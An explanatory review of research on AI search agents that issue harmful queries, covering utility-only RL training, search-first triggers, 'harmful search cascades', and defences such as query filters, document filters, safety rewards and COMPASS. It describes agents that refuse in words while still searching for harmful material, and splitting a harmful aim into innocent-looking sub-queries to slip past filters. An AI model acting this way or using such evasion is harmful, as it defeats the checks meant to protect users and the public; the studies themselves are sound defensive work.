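# Defences against harmful searching by AI search agents: query filters, retrieval gates and safety rewards

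## How search agents work and where a defence can act

A search agent is a language model that decides during its reasoning when to search, writes its own queries and answers from the results. In older retrieval-augmented generation, a program runs a single search on the user's words and gives the results to the model. A search agent can search several times, with each query building on the last result, which helps with questions that require combining several facts. It can also answer without searching.

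It also creates a safety problem. An instruction-tuned model, one trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, will typically refuse to explain how to track someone's location without their consent. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same model with a search tool may fetch court cases on the subject and turn them into an informative but unsafe summary. Defences against this act at different points in the agent's working loop.

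### One question, step by step

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a training recipe that several later safety studies build on. The paper includes a complete rollout from it, meaning one full run of the agent on one request, with its reasoning, queries, retrieved text and answer. The question is harmless: in what city and state was the singer behind the women's fragrance "Curious" born?

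The model first writes out the information it needs. It then writes a query, "Curious fragrance information", between two markers specified in its prompt. When it writes the closing marker, ordinary software sends the query to a search engine and pastes the top passages into the text between another pair of markers. One passage names Britney Spears. The model reasons that it now needs her birthplace, searches for it and gets a passage naming McComb, Mississippi. It could answer at this point, but it first runs one more search, on the location of McComb. A model that the same team trained without a search engine guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston.

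The loop ends when the model writes an answer or reaches its action limit, which was four in these experiments. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts an instruction to rethink.

In Zhan and colleagues' notation, the model reads a context C(t) at each step t of the loop. This context holds the agent's instructions, the user's request and all the earlier reasoning, queries and passages. The model outputs either more reasoning with a new query q(t), or the final answer. The retriever returns passages D(t) = R(q(t)), which join the context for step t + 1. This matters for safety because retrieved text sits in the same context as the user's request and influences everything the model writes afterwards. Each query also depends on what the previous one retrieved, so nobody can work out the full list of queries from the request in advance.

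### What the training rewards

An instruction-tuned model can run this loop from a prompt alone, but it searches better after reinforcement learning. The model produces rollouts, a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring rollouts become more likely. The objective of Jin and colleagues is, in slightly simplified notation:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

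Here x is a question, y a rollout and r its reward. The model in training is π, and π₀ is a frozen reference model, normally a copy of π from before training. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. Search-R1 used β = 0.001.

The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer as a string and 0 if it does not. Search-R1 had no reward for format because the model already kept to the required structure well enough. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, a follow-up by Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), added a format reward. A correct answer in the wrong format earned a little less than 1, and a wrong answer in the right format earned a little more than 0. With PPO, one of two common training algorithms, this raised the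 average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter base model (one without instruction tuning) from 0.303 to 0.389. The accuracy of instruction-tuned models changed less, rising in some cases and falling in others.

Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, studied what this kind of training does to safety, and they list every case their reward distinguishes:

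| Outcome of the rollout | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, valid format | 1.0 |
| Correct answer, invalid format | 0.8 |
| Wrong answer, valid format, correct answer present in a retrieved passage | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer, valid format, correct answer not in any retrieved passage | 0.2 |
| Wrong answer, invalid format | 0.1 |
| No answer, invalid format | 0.0 |

The reward has no term for harm. Apart from its format, a query affects the score only through whether it helped to find the answer, so a harmful query that led to the right answer string would get full marks. Other training recipes differ in their details but also leave out harm. Zhan and colleagues subtract a small penalty for bad format when they train their comparison agent. *ReSearch* (2025) also trains from simple signals about the final outcome, with no worked examples of reasoning for the model to copy. Yang and colleagues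 describe one framework that gives a bonus for using search and another that gives partial credit for individual tool-use steps. Training like this, which rewards correct answers and format but has no safety term, is utility-only training.

The questions used in this training are trivia, mostly from public datasets such as Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and few of them could prompt a dangerous query, so the training does not teach harmful searching directly. It does teach the model to search more. In Search-R1, the number of searches per question rose during training. Yang and colleagues argue that the model also learns to write queries that mirror the request, because those find answers. That habit is useful for perfume questions, but with a harmful request it can produce a harmful search cascade, which is several harmful queries in a row.

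The KL penalty protects against this only indirectly. It ties the model to a starting point that refuses harmful requests, but the training computes it on rollouts for the same trivia questions. It therefore keeps the model close to its old behaviour on those questions, and constrains its behaviour on a request for bomb-making instructions only as far as the two are linked inside the model.

Training adjusts the model only on text that the model wrote and masks the retrieved passages. When Jin and colleagues tested training without this masking, the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter base model fell from 0.431 to 0.343. Because the model writes the search queries, training shapes them directly, and a safety term in the reward can do the same.

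Most of this training uses one of two algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network to predict a rollout's reward, and credits the model's text according to how far the actual reward exceeds the prediction. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) doesn't use a second network. It samples several rollouts for the same question and compares each one's reward with the group average. In Search-R1, GRPO learned faster but its reward could collapse after many steps, while PPO stayed stable.

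### Where a defence can act

The earliest point at which a defence can act is the user's request. A classifier can check the request before the agent does anything, but it has no information about what the agent would do next. Yang and colleagues show a model that refuses to explain money laundering and searches for its consequences instead. Blocking the request would stop that harmless search along with the harmful ones. Users can also disguise a request with a jailbreak prompt, often as role-play, and the classifier then has only the disguised version to assess.

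The next defence is a query filter, a classifier that judges each query before the agent sends it and blocks the harmful ones. It is the last check before anything leaves the system, but it may have little context to judge from. The query judge of Zhan and colleagues receives only the query, without the request or the earlier queries. Under its instructions, searches for step-by-step help with wrongdoing are unsafe, while searches for news, history or factual background are usually benign. In one of the paper's examples, an agent is asked how to kidnap someone in New York and searches for "kidnapping cases in New York 2024". That query would probably pass under those instructions. The central problem that *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses is that an agent can split a harmful aim into sub-queries that each look innocent, and then combine the results.

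A retrieval gate is any rule or learned policy that decides whether, when or how retrieval runs. It can use the request and the reasoning so far, but not what the search would return. Blocking a search can keep outside text from leading the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The gate does not stop the model from using harmful knowledge from its original training.

After the search returns passages, a document filter can remove harmful or unreliable ones before the agent reads them. This is the first chance to inspect the retrieved content, but the query has already been sent. The filter also has to judge a page largely by its content, while the harm often depends on how someone uses it. For example, a court report that describes how a kidnapping was carried out is ordinary reading for most people who open it.

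A check on the final answer examines the complete text, so of the checks that run while the agent works, it is the best able to catch a harmful answer assembled from harmless parts. It runs too late to stop any of the searches, and if it blocks the answer, the user gets nothing unless the system can write a safer replacement.

Unlike these defences, a training reward changes the model's behaviour in advance. During training, a judge can see the original request and score any part of the rollout, including the queries. After training, the agent runs without that judge and relies on what it learned from the requests and kinds of misbehaviour that the scoring covered. Zhan and colleagues score the final answer and add a query-level reward for each search. Shen and colleagues object that this leaves other steps unsupervised, such as risky early reasoning or reasoning over risky retrieved text.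 Yang and colleagues compute a penalty from the model's internal activations at the moment it starts a query, rather than from a judge's reading of the text.

### Harmful requests and misleading pages

So far the danger has come from users who ask for something harmful and get help from an agent that should refuse. Yang and colleagues describe this threat, which requires no technical access because any user of a chat interface can tell a model to start with a search.

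A search agent can also harm a user who asks an innocent question, if it lands on a page that misleads it. The page may contain false content or a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in the page for the model to follow. A defence against malicious users may not work against misleading pages, and vice versa. A query filter cannot help when the question and the query are both harmless and the problem is in the page. A document filter that looks for false claims may let through an accurate description of a crime, which is what a malicious user wants.

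Both can occur in a single rollout. Zhan and colleagues describe an agent that receives a harmful request and starts searching for a benign purpose, such as explaining the legal consequences of kidnapping. The pages it finds, in which nobody has planted anything, contain operational details of real crimes, and the model drifts towards repeating them.

Most of the defences covered here, including the SafeSearch training method from Zhan and colleagues, deal with harmful requests. A separate project, also called SafeSearch, is a benchmark that exposes agents to unreliable web pages.

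### How the studies measure safety and usefulness

The harmful rate is the share of answers to harmful requests that a judge labels unsafe. An agent could bring this to zero by refusing everything, so Zhan and colleagues also measure the average helpfulness of the answers that the judge labels safe, on a scale from 1 to 4. A flat refusal scores 1, and a full answer that stays within the safety rules scores 4.

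Helpfulness scores are hard to compare between agents, because each score averages only the answers that weren't harmful. On WildTeaming, a collection of jailbreak prompts, one untrained search agent had a harmful rate of 83.9% and a helpfulness score of 2.79. That score covers only about 80 of the agent's 500 answers, and a safer agent's score would cover far more.

Search safety measures how safe an agent's queries are. In Yang and colleagues' version, a judge rates each query from 1 (the search will provide information on carrying out harmful activities) to 5 (it will not). They rescale the ratings to 0–100, so that a 4 becomes 75, and average them. This average can also mislead. When the team forced a small Llama model to start with ten searches instead of one, the later queries drifted towards harmless topics and search safety rose from 12.6 to 34.8. But the safety score of the answers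 fell from 73.2 to 59.0, because a few harmful queries at the start were enough to make them less safe.

Exact-match accuracy measures usefulness as the share of ordinary questions on which the agent's answer matches the reference answer after minor clean-up of the text. It needs no judge. It counts a correct answer in different words as wrong, but it applies the same rule to every agent.

The other three measures depend on a judge, which in these studies is a second language model that is given a written rubric and the text to assess, and returns a label or a score. Zhan and colleagues checked theirs against human labels on 192 answers. Their main judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, agreed with the humans on safety 89.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed 94.3% of the time, and Llama Guard 4, a widely used safety classifier, agreed 78.1% of the time. Agreement on helpfulness was weaker,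 with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.50 for the main judge.

Yang and colleagues used a different judge, Prometheus-2, with a different rating scale. Its search safety ratings were within one point of the human ratings 90% of the time. It was somewhat lenient, giving answers an average safety score of 75.0, compared with 70.0 from the human raters, partly because it sometimes misclassified a refined follow-up query as a kind of refusal.

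The measured harmful rates depend on the choice of judge. When Zhan and colleagues scored their agents again with Claude Sonnet 4, the safety-trained agent's harmful rate on WildTeaming rose from 1.9% to 15.7%. On the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark, a set of plainer harmful requests, its rate rose from 2.2% to 7.2%, while the untrained agent's rose only from 29.1% to 32.0%. The ranking did not change, and the defence still looks strong. But GPT-OSS-20B, the original judge, had also supplied the reward during training. An agent can learn to satisfy the judge that trains it, which may be why the safety-trained agent's figures rose so much more in relative terms. In any case, a judge that disagrees with humans on about one answer in nine is poorly suited to measuring a rate near 2%.

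Studies test search agents in different ways. Shen and colleagues follow the test sets of Zhan and colleagues but use GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Yang and colleagues draw their requests from four other collections, grade on a scale instead of with the yes-or-no label that Zhan and colleagues use, and take many of their measurements after forcing the agent to search first. Some agents search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and others search Google. If one paper reports a harmful rate of 10% and another reports 20%, any of these differences may explain the gap. Comparisons are reliable only between agents that the same team ran on the same requests with the same judge.

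## What tests of unprotected agents found, and the defences first proposed

Giving a model a search tool makes it better at answering ordinary questions, but in most tests it also makes the model more likely to give harmful answers. Zhan and colleagues measured both effects by running the same models in four set-ups. The plain model answered from its own knowledge. Always-on retrieval, the older approach known as retrieval-augmented generation, ran one automatic search per request. The untrained agent had instructions for searching and could choose to search up to three times. The trained agent had also gone through utility-only training with PPO. All searches used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

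The table shows harmful rates, averaged over three runs, on two sets of plainly worded harmful requests: 919 from the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark (RRB) and 313 from StrongREJECT. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The team had the resources to train only the two smallest models.

| Model | Requests | Plain model | Always-on retrieval | Untrained agent | Trained agent |
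|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | RRB | 29.8% | 50.9% | 39.8% | 51.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | StrongREJECT | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% | 63.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | RRB | 16.2% | 44.3% | 29.1% | 32.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | StrongREJECT | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% | 36.3% |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B | RRB | 5.9% | 9.9% | 12.7% | – |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B | StrongREJECT | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% | – |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | RRB | 10.5% | 21.7% | 11.8% | – |
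| Qwen-2.5-14B | StrongREJECT | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% | – |

For the 7B Qwen model on RRB, the harmful rate nearly doubled when the model became an agent, and rose a little further after training. Always-on retrieval produced a higher harmful rate than either the untrained or the trained agent. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to the fact that an agent can choose not to search, while always-on retrieval removes that choice. The same model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, rose from 39.2% as a plain model to 45.5% as an untrained agent and 54.9% after training, so developers have a strong reason to train agents this way.

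The 14B model was the exception. When it became an agent, its harmful rate barely changed on RRB and fell slightly on StrongREJECT, while its accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, rose from 25.1% to 37.5%. Always-on retrieval still roughly doubled its harmful rate on both sets, so as an agent it may have searched less often on harmful requests or written safer queries. The Mistral model was the safest of the four without search, but its harmful rate on StrongREJECT rose almost sixfold when it became an agent.

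On WildTeaming, the collection of jailbreak prompts, the rate of harmful answers differed little between set-ups. The plain 7B model gave harmful answers to 81.7% of the prompts, the untrained agent to 83.9% and the trained agent to 87.3%. The plain model's rate was already high, which left little room for search to raise it.

The effect of training also depends on the algorithm. Utility-only training made the agents more harmful with PPO, but the only GRPO agent in the comparison, a 7B agent, became safer. Its harmful rate was 23.0% on RRB and 20.0% on StrongREJECT, compared with 29.1% and 27.3% for the untrained agent. Its accuracy on ordinary questions was about the same as the 7B PPO agent's. Its safe answers were less helpful, which would fit with more flat refusals.

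### Why the link between unsafe queries and harmful answers is not proof of cause

Zhan and colleagues then sorted the agents' answers by whether the agent had made no search, only safe queries or at least one unsafe query. On RRB and StrongREJECT, the rate of harmful answers was lowest without a search and highest with an unsafe query. Across all the agents, searching correlated with harmful answers (r = 0.75, p = 0.01), especially when the queries were unsafe. Utility-only training with PPO made the 7B agent search more often on harmful requests, and a larger share of those searches were unsafe.

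A harmful request could cause both the unsafe query and the harmful answer, so blocking the query might not prevent the harm. Suppose a model would comply with a request for help with a fake bomb threat whether or not it could search. It will probably write an unsafe query and then a harmful answer, but the answer might be just as harmful if the search returned nothing.

The measurement could also inflate the link. GPT-OSS-20B judged both the queries and the answers, and was told both times to choose "unsafe" when unsure. If it is strict about a subject, it will tend to mark both the query and the answer as unsafe. The correlation is also probably between averages for whole groups of answers, because with r = 0.75, a p-value of 0.01 corresponds to only about ten data points. Such averages can correlate strongly even when the link between individual queries and answers is weak.

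On WildTeaming, the pattern weakened and partly reversed. Zhan and colleagues explain that the jailbreaks already produce harmful answers without search, so an unsafe query adds little. This explanation is plausible, and it also shows that agents often don't need harmful searches to give harmful answers.

A better test is to intervene. Comparing the plain model with always-on retrieval does this for retrieved text. The model and the requests stay the same, and the harmful rate rises sharply with retrieval. But the instructions also change. All the prompts told the model to support "ANY user instruction", which may have raised the harmful rate in every set-up, but only some described documents or a search tool. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), a study of refusal signals inside agents, leaves open which parts of an agent's context weaken refusal. Zhan and colleagues tested the effect of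 unsafe queries directly by blocking them with a filter they call Search Block. The harmful rate fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the correlation comes from something other than the queries.

### Harmful search cascades

Yang and colleagues studied the narrower question of how training to search affects a model that has already learned to refuse. They trained Qwen-2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama-3.2 model with 3 billion, using both PPO and GRPO, and let them search either Google or a local copy of Wikipedia. They drew 1,170 harmful requests from four public collections, covering subjects such as cybercrime, social engineering and fake news, and used 871 of them in the main tests.

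Besides search safety, their judge scored each response for refusal and answer safety, also from 0 to 100. To check the judge's scores, two people rated the trained 7B Qwen agent's responses to 100 requests. Their ratings agreed well with the judge's, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.88 on the three measures, although all 100 responses came from one agent in one test condition.

When asked directly, the trained agents refused about as strongly as the models they started from. With local search, the trained 7B Qwen agent had a refusal score of 92.5, compared with 91.8 for the instruction-tuned model. The trained Llama agent scored 97.1, compared with 96.2 for its instruction-tuned model. With Google search, the trained Qwen agent scored slightly lower than its starting model, 91.1 compared with 95.8. In many responses, the model refused and then ran a harmless search on the same subject.

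But an agent can refuse in its answer and still search for harmful material. The trained Llama agent had a refusal score of 97.2 with Google, yet it issued harmful queries in 57.1% of cases. The 14B Qwen agent, trained with GRPO, had a refusal score of 94.5 but a search safety score of only 22.8. Neither agent had been manipulated. These results also make the 14B result from Zhan and colleagues look less reassuring, because their 14B agent had no search training and they judged its answers rather than its queries.

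Yang and colleagues then added a trigger, a short piece of text that makes the model search before it can refuse. In some versions they put the trigger in the user's message, and in others at the start of the model's response, which requires more access. The trigger contains nothing harmful and doesn't disguise the request.

With the trigger, the trained agents often ran a series of harmful searches. In the paper's example about money laundering, the instruction-tuned model runs one safe search and stops, while the trained agent runs three harmful searches, each on a different stage of the process. In another example, the agent's first query repeats the request almost word for word. When the results are too general, the agent narrows the query, then narrows it again. Training had rewarded the same persistence on trivia questions.

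The queries also became closer in meaning to the requests. On a standard measure of text similarity, where 1 is the closest match, their similarity rose from 0.62 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.79 to 0.91 for Llama. However, the cascades of queries were usually short. In the human check, which used the trigger, the Qwen agent issued 176 queries for 100 requests, an average of 1.76 per request.

The paper's headline falls in search safety, up to 68.6% for Qwen and 69.6% for Llama, measure how much the trigger matters, not how much harm the training did. They match the trained Qwen agent's fall from 72.3 without the trigger to 22.7 with it, and the trained Llama agent's fall from 37.5 to 11.4. The paper describes the falls as "relative to" the instruction-tuned models, but its own scores don't support that comparison.

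Before training, the instruction-tuned models also searched unsafely under the trigger. On 271 of the requests, their search safety scores were 36.1 for Qwen and 27.6 for Llama. The trained agents' scores on the main set ranged from 21.5 to 46.0 for Qwen and from 11.4 to 29.6 for Llama, depending on the version of the trigger and the search engine. Both ranges include the corresponding score from before training, though the comparison is rough because the sets of requests differ. In Yang and colleagues' plot of search safety for the first five queries of a run, the trained Qwen agent scores below its starting model at every position. Training therefore seems to make searching less safe, but by much less than 69%.

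Refusal is a poor measure of safety on its own. One version of the trigger made the model open with a sentence of refusal and then search. The Qwen agent's refusal score stayed at 92.5, the same as without the trigger, but its search safety fell from 72.3 to 46.0 and its answer safety from 89.5 to 70.9. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), which compares agents for scientific work with their underlying models, similarly warns that refusal rates and attack success rates measure different outcomes, and that neither can be worked out from the other.

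Yang and colleagues found that GRPO damaged search safety more than PPO did. They suggest that GRPO gives every part of a successful run equal credit, which would strongly reinforce queries that copy the request. In the tests by Zhan and colleagues, however, the GRPO agent gave safer answers than the PPO agent. Both results can be right, because Yang and colleagues' result concerns queries under a trigger, while Zhan and colleagues' concerns answers without one. The training settings may also matter. Zhan and colleagues found GRPO unstable and report using a KL coefficient of 0.05 with it, compared with 0.01 for PPO. The higher value would hold the model closer to its starting behaviour.

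The team trained each combination of model, algorithm and search engine only once, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance. The overall fall under the trigger is too large and consistent to be due to chance. The requests were all single sentences, and the agents had none of the protections that a company might add to a product.

### Retrieval without search training

Some of this harm appears in models that were never trained to search with reinforcement learning. *RAG LLMs Are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), cited by Zhan and colleagues, found that models are more likely to produce toxic or illegal content with ordinary retrieval-augmented generation than without it. The always-on retrieval results above fit that finding.

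Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, studied agents that can decide when to search. They tested four small open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each without retrieval, with Wikipedia and with the open web. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen-2.5-3B refused 96% of the time without retrieval and 68% with Wikipedia. With the web it refused 55% or 82% of the time, depending on which software ran the agent. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell less, from 96% to between 85% and 89%. In an earlier version of the paper, they called the effect "safety devolution".

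The team also tested "uncensored" copies of the open models, which lack the internal signal that produces refusals. The paper says that agents built on safety-trained models often behave less safely than these uncensored models do without retrieval. Its refusal rates support this for questions about social bias, where the Llama agents, for instance, refused less often than uncensored Llama. But they don't support it for either set of harmful requests, where every agent refused at least as often as the uncensored copy of its model.

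Yu and colleagues also tried a simple defence, prompting the agent to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns before writing a query and to check its answer before giving it. The results were mixed, though Yu and colleagues conclude that such prompts fail to prevent the loss of safety. On the first set of harmful requests, the prompts raised the refusal rate of one Qwen web agent from 55% to 77%, and that of one Gemma web agent from 83% to 95%, close to Gemma's 98% without retrieval. On the second set, the same Qwen agent's refusal rate fell from 67% to 65%. A prompt is easy to add, but we can't predict from these results when it will work.

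Researchers disagree about why retrieval makes models less safe. Zhan and colleagues suspect that harmful details in the retrieved pages lead the model to repeat them. Yu and colleagues found that the loss of safety hardly depended on how accurate or extensive the retrieval was, and they argue that the mere presence of retrieved text changes how the model behaves. If they are right, removing the most harmful pages will not help much.

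### The four defences that Yang and colleagues first proposed

In the October 2025 version of their paper, Yang and colleagues listed four possible defences without testing any of them: a classifier that blocks retrieval for harmful queries, a reward that penalises such queries, training on safe search trajectories, and further tuning after reinforcement learning. In the 2026 version, they instead tested a penalty computed from the model's internal activations.

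The proposal for a classifier omits most of the details that would determine whether it works. It doesn't specify whether the classifier receives only the query or also the request and the earlier searches, which it would need to catch a harmful aim split into innocent-looking queries. It also doesn't specify what happens after a block. The agent could receive an empty result, a warning or an instruction to refuse, or the run could end. An agent that receives an empty result may reword the query and try again, or answer from memory. Search Block, the filter that Zhan and colleagues tested, skips the search and lets the agent carry on.

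A reward that penalises harmful queries needs a human or automated judge to identify them, and a penalty of the right size. If the penalty is too small, the reward for a correct answer will outweigh it. If it is too large, the agent may learn to avoid the penalty by never searching. Developers would also have to add harmful requests to the training data, because the trivia questions used in utility-only training would give the judge little to penalise. Zhan and colleagues added such requests, and their query-level reward both rewards safe queries and penalises unsafe ones.

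#### Training on safe trajectories

Training on safe trajectories means training the model to copy rollouts that show good behaviour, but the proposal doesn't define a good example. On a harmful request, the model could refuse at once, or it could search for legal or safety information and give a limited answer. A model that learns only from immediate refusals might refuse too much, and would get no practice at handling risky text it retrieves. It is also unclear when this training should happen. If it comes before reinforcement learning, the later training may reduce its effect, as it seems to reduce the safety gained from instruction tuning.

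COMPASS, the method from Shen and colleagues, comes closest to testing this. It first searches for ways an agent could go wrong. Given a harmful request, Qwen-2.5-7B generates different queries and answers, which form a branching tree of possible runs. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores each step by how well it hides the harmful aim and how likely it is to lead to a harmful answer. The program uses these scores to choose which branch to explore next, with a bonus for branches it has visited less often, so it doesn't have to complete every run.

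When a run ends in a harmful answer, COMPASS goes back to the first step whose risk passed a set threshold and prompts the original Qwen model to identify the danger and write a safer replacement. It does the same for later risky steps and for the final answer. It also uses some high-risk steps from runs that ended harmlessly, so that the agent learns to avoid such steps even when they don't lead to a harmful answer. Each resulting pair contains a safe and an unsafe action for the same situation.

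Training has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns the search routine by copying examples. The second uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) explains, learns directly from pairs of better and worse responses and needs no separate reward model. For a situation s with a safe action a⁺ and an unsafe action a⁻, the training minimises:

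−log σ( β · [ log(π(a⁺|s) / π₀(a⁺|s)) − log(π(a⁻|s) / π₀(a⁻|s)) ] )

Here π and π₀ are again the model in training and its frozen reference. The first logarithm inside the brackets measures how much more likely the safe action has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the unsafe action. The function σ maps the difference between them to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly that difference affects training. The loss falls as the first logarithm increases relative to the second.

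Shen and colleagues started with 8,000 ordinary questions and 2,000 harmful prompts, far fewer than the 79,000 or so questions and 12,000 harmful prompts that Zhan and colleagues used, and still report a favourable balance between safety and usefulness. That is encouraging for learning from corrected steps, but COMPASS trains instruction-tuned models directly, with DPO where other methods use reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the safe habits would survive later utility-only training. Also, none of its three sets of harmful requests is designed to make the agent search first, which is the weakness that led Yang and colleagues to propose the defence.

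#### Tuning after reinforcement learning

The last proposal is to repair the model after reinforcement learning has damaged it. This would suit a developer who doesn't want to retrain an existing agent from the start. The proposal doesn't specify the data, the tuning method, the amount of tuning or how to preserve the agent's search skills. COMPASS doesn't test this approach, because the models it tunes have not been through utility-only training.

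Safety training may make an agent less capable if it comes after training for usefulness. Zhan and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025) on this "safety tax" in reasoning models, which became safer but less capable. Zhan and colleagues avoided the problem by mixing harmless and harmful requests in a single round of training. They didn't train a two-stage agent for comparison, so their results show that mixed training can work, but not that it works better than adding safety training later.

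An experiment on another kind of agent shows how a later repair might go wrong. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tried 16 DPO settings on a tool-using customer-service agent. One setting improved its results in all three reported areas (airline, retail and banking). Another reduced its banking score to 0.01, and a third made it lose existing skills in airline and retail tasks.

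The formula above helps to explain this, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two actions. It can fall while both become less likely, as long as the worse one falls faster. In a search agent, the safe query could become rarer along with the harmful one, and something that appeared in neither example would replace them. The tool-use study found that good versions of the model could be chosen more reliably by checking whether the preferred action had become more likely than in the reference model. The study did not measure safety, so its results don't show whether tuning would repair a search agent. Testing that would mean tuning an agent on safe searches after utility-only training, then measuring its accuracy and search safety again, with and without the trigger.

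## Experiments that block harmful queries or remove harmful documents

A filter leaves the agent unchanged, so a developer can add one to a model that somebody else trained. The software pauses the run at each query and sends the query to a classifier. If the classifier returns a score, the developer chooses the threshold above which a query counts as harmful. Harmless queries go to the search engine. When a query is classified as harmful, the software has to do something else, because the model is waiting for results.

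If the run continues after a filter blocks a query, the agent may answer from memory or refuse. Refusal seems more likely if the software inserts a notice explaining the block. The agent may also reword the query and try again, and the filter may catch or miss the new version. A developer who doesn't want to rely on the model's response to a block can end the run at the first harmful query.

### Search Block and Document Filter

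Zhan and colleagues tested two filters on agents they had trained for utility only, using PPO. Search Block skips the search when a query is unsafe. Document Filter lets the search run and removes unsafe documents from the results. This filter doesn't check whether text is true, so it doesn't defend against unreliable pages.

In the table, the first three columns of figures show harmful rates and the last three show exact-match accuracy on ordinary questions. Bamboogle is a set of 125 questions that Google's search engine answers wrongly.

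| Agent | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no filter | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% | 54.9% | 38.3% | 38.7% |
| 7B, Search Block | 30.5% | 31.1% | 84.7% | 54.6% | 38.3% | 40.8% |
| 7B, Document Filter | 31.7% | 35.2% | 85.7% | 55.1% | 37.9% | 39.6% |
| 3B, no filter | 51.4% | 63.5% | 88.6% | 49.5% | 34.7% | 28.5% |
| 3B, Search Block | 50.5% | 55.3% | 88.8% | 47.7% | 32.7% | 25.6% |
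| 3B, Document Filter | 49.5% | 62.1% | 88.0% | 50.7% | 31.8% | 25.9% |

A filter made a clear difference only on StrongREJECT, where Search Block lowered the 7B agent's harmful rate by 5.2 percentage points and the 3B agent's by 8.2. The other changes were small, and most were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that controlling the query works better than controlling the documents. For the 7B agent, Search Block did better than Document Filter on all three sets, but by only about one point on RRB and WildTeaming. For the 3B agent, Document Filter did slightly better on those two sets. The evidence for this conclusion therefore comes mostly from StrongREJECT.

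The filters barely affected the 7B agent's accuracy, while the 3B agent lost two or three points on HotpotQA. These results are weak evidence about false alarms, since trivia questions contain little that a filter would block. The team tested some agents on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, but not the agents with filters.

The paper doesn't report what the agent receives after Search Block skips a search or how many queries the filter blocked. It includes the instructions for judging queries but not documents, so it is unclear what counted as an unsafe document.

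### Why so little changed

Many harmful answers involved no search, so neither filter could affect them. The unfiltered 7B agent answered without searching in 27% of its runs on RRB, 31% on StrongREJECT and 38% on WildTeaming.

In the other runs, the agent still answers after a block. The plain 7B model, which cannot search, gives a rough idea of how much a filter could reduce harmful answers. Its harmful rate on RRB was 16.2%, half that of the trained agent. Undoing the whole effect of search and training would have lowered the agent's rate by about 16 points, but Search Block lowered it by 1.9. On StrongREJECT, Search Block lowered the rate by 5.2 points out of a possible 22. The comparison is loose because the two systems have different prompts, the agent has had extra training, and Search Block still lets safe queries through. Safe queries may contribute to some of the harmful answers,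 since Zhan and colleagues found that agents can produce such answers even when they receive only safe documents.

An unsafe query may also be more a sign of compliance than a cause of it. If so, it is more useful as a warning. Software that ended the run at the first unsafe query would prevent any harmful answer that would have followed. Search Block uses the same warning only to withhold some search results. Zhan and colleagues did not test the stricter rule, which would also leave the user without an answer whenever a safe query was wrongly flagged.

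This test was narrow and may understate the value of filters. It covered two small models from the same family, and a single judge model scored all the answers. The agents searched only Wikipedia, which has few working instructions for crimes, so blocking a search kept little dangerous information from them. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous material is more common on the open web. A page blocked there might contain something the model doesn't know.

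Filters may also do more for models that are safer to begin with. Most of the Mistral model's harmful answers on StrongREJECT appeared only when it became an agent, so a filter could prevent more of them. The team did not try either filter on that model. The results are evidence against adding a search filter to an agent that readily gives harmful answers anyway, but they don't show how much a filter would help an agent that usually refuses.

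### How a filter's errors add up

The accuracy of Search Block is also unknown. Zhan and colleagues checked their judge's labels against human labels for answers, but not for queries. Accuracy matters more for a search agent than for a chatbot that answers once, because the agent can send several queries per task and the filter can misjudge each one.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a filter misses 10% of harmful queries and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones, and that an agent makes five queries per run. If the errors are independent, at least one query gets through in 41% of runs where all five are harmful (1 − 0.9⁵). The filter also interrupts about 10% of runs where all five are harmless (1 − 0.98⁵).

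Now suppose one query in 1,000 is harmful. Of 100,000 queries, 100 are harmful, and the filter catches 90 of them. It also blocks 2% of the 99,900 harmless queries, which is 1,998. Only 90 of the 2,088 blocked queries, or about 4%, are harmful. A person reviewing them would read more than 20 harmless queries for every harmful one.

The filter's errors within a run are unlikely to be independent. The queries in a harmful search cascade resemble each other, so wording that gets past the filter once will probably get past it again. The next table compares independent errors with the opposite extreme, in which the filter classifies every query in a run the same way. The last row assumes that one run in 1,000 is harmful and that the queries in a run are either all harmful or all harmless.

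| Event | Independent errors | Same verdict throughout the run |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five harmful queries gets through | 41% | 10% |
| All five harmful queries get through | 0.001% | 10% |
| A harmless five-query run is interrupted | 10% | 2% |
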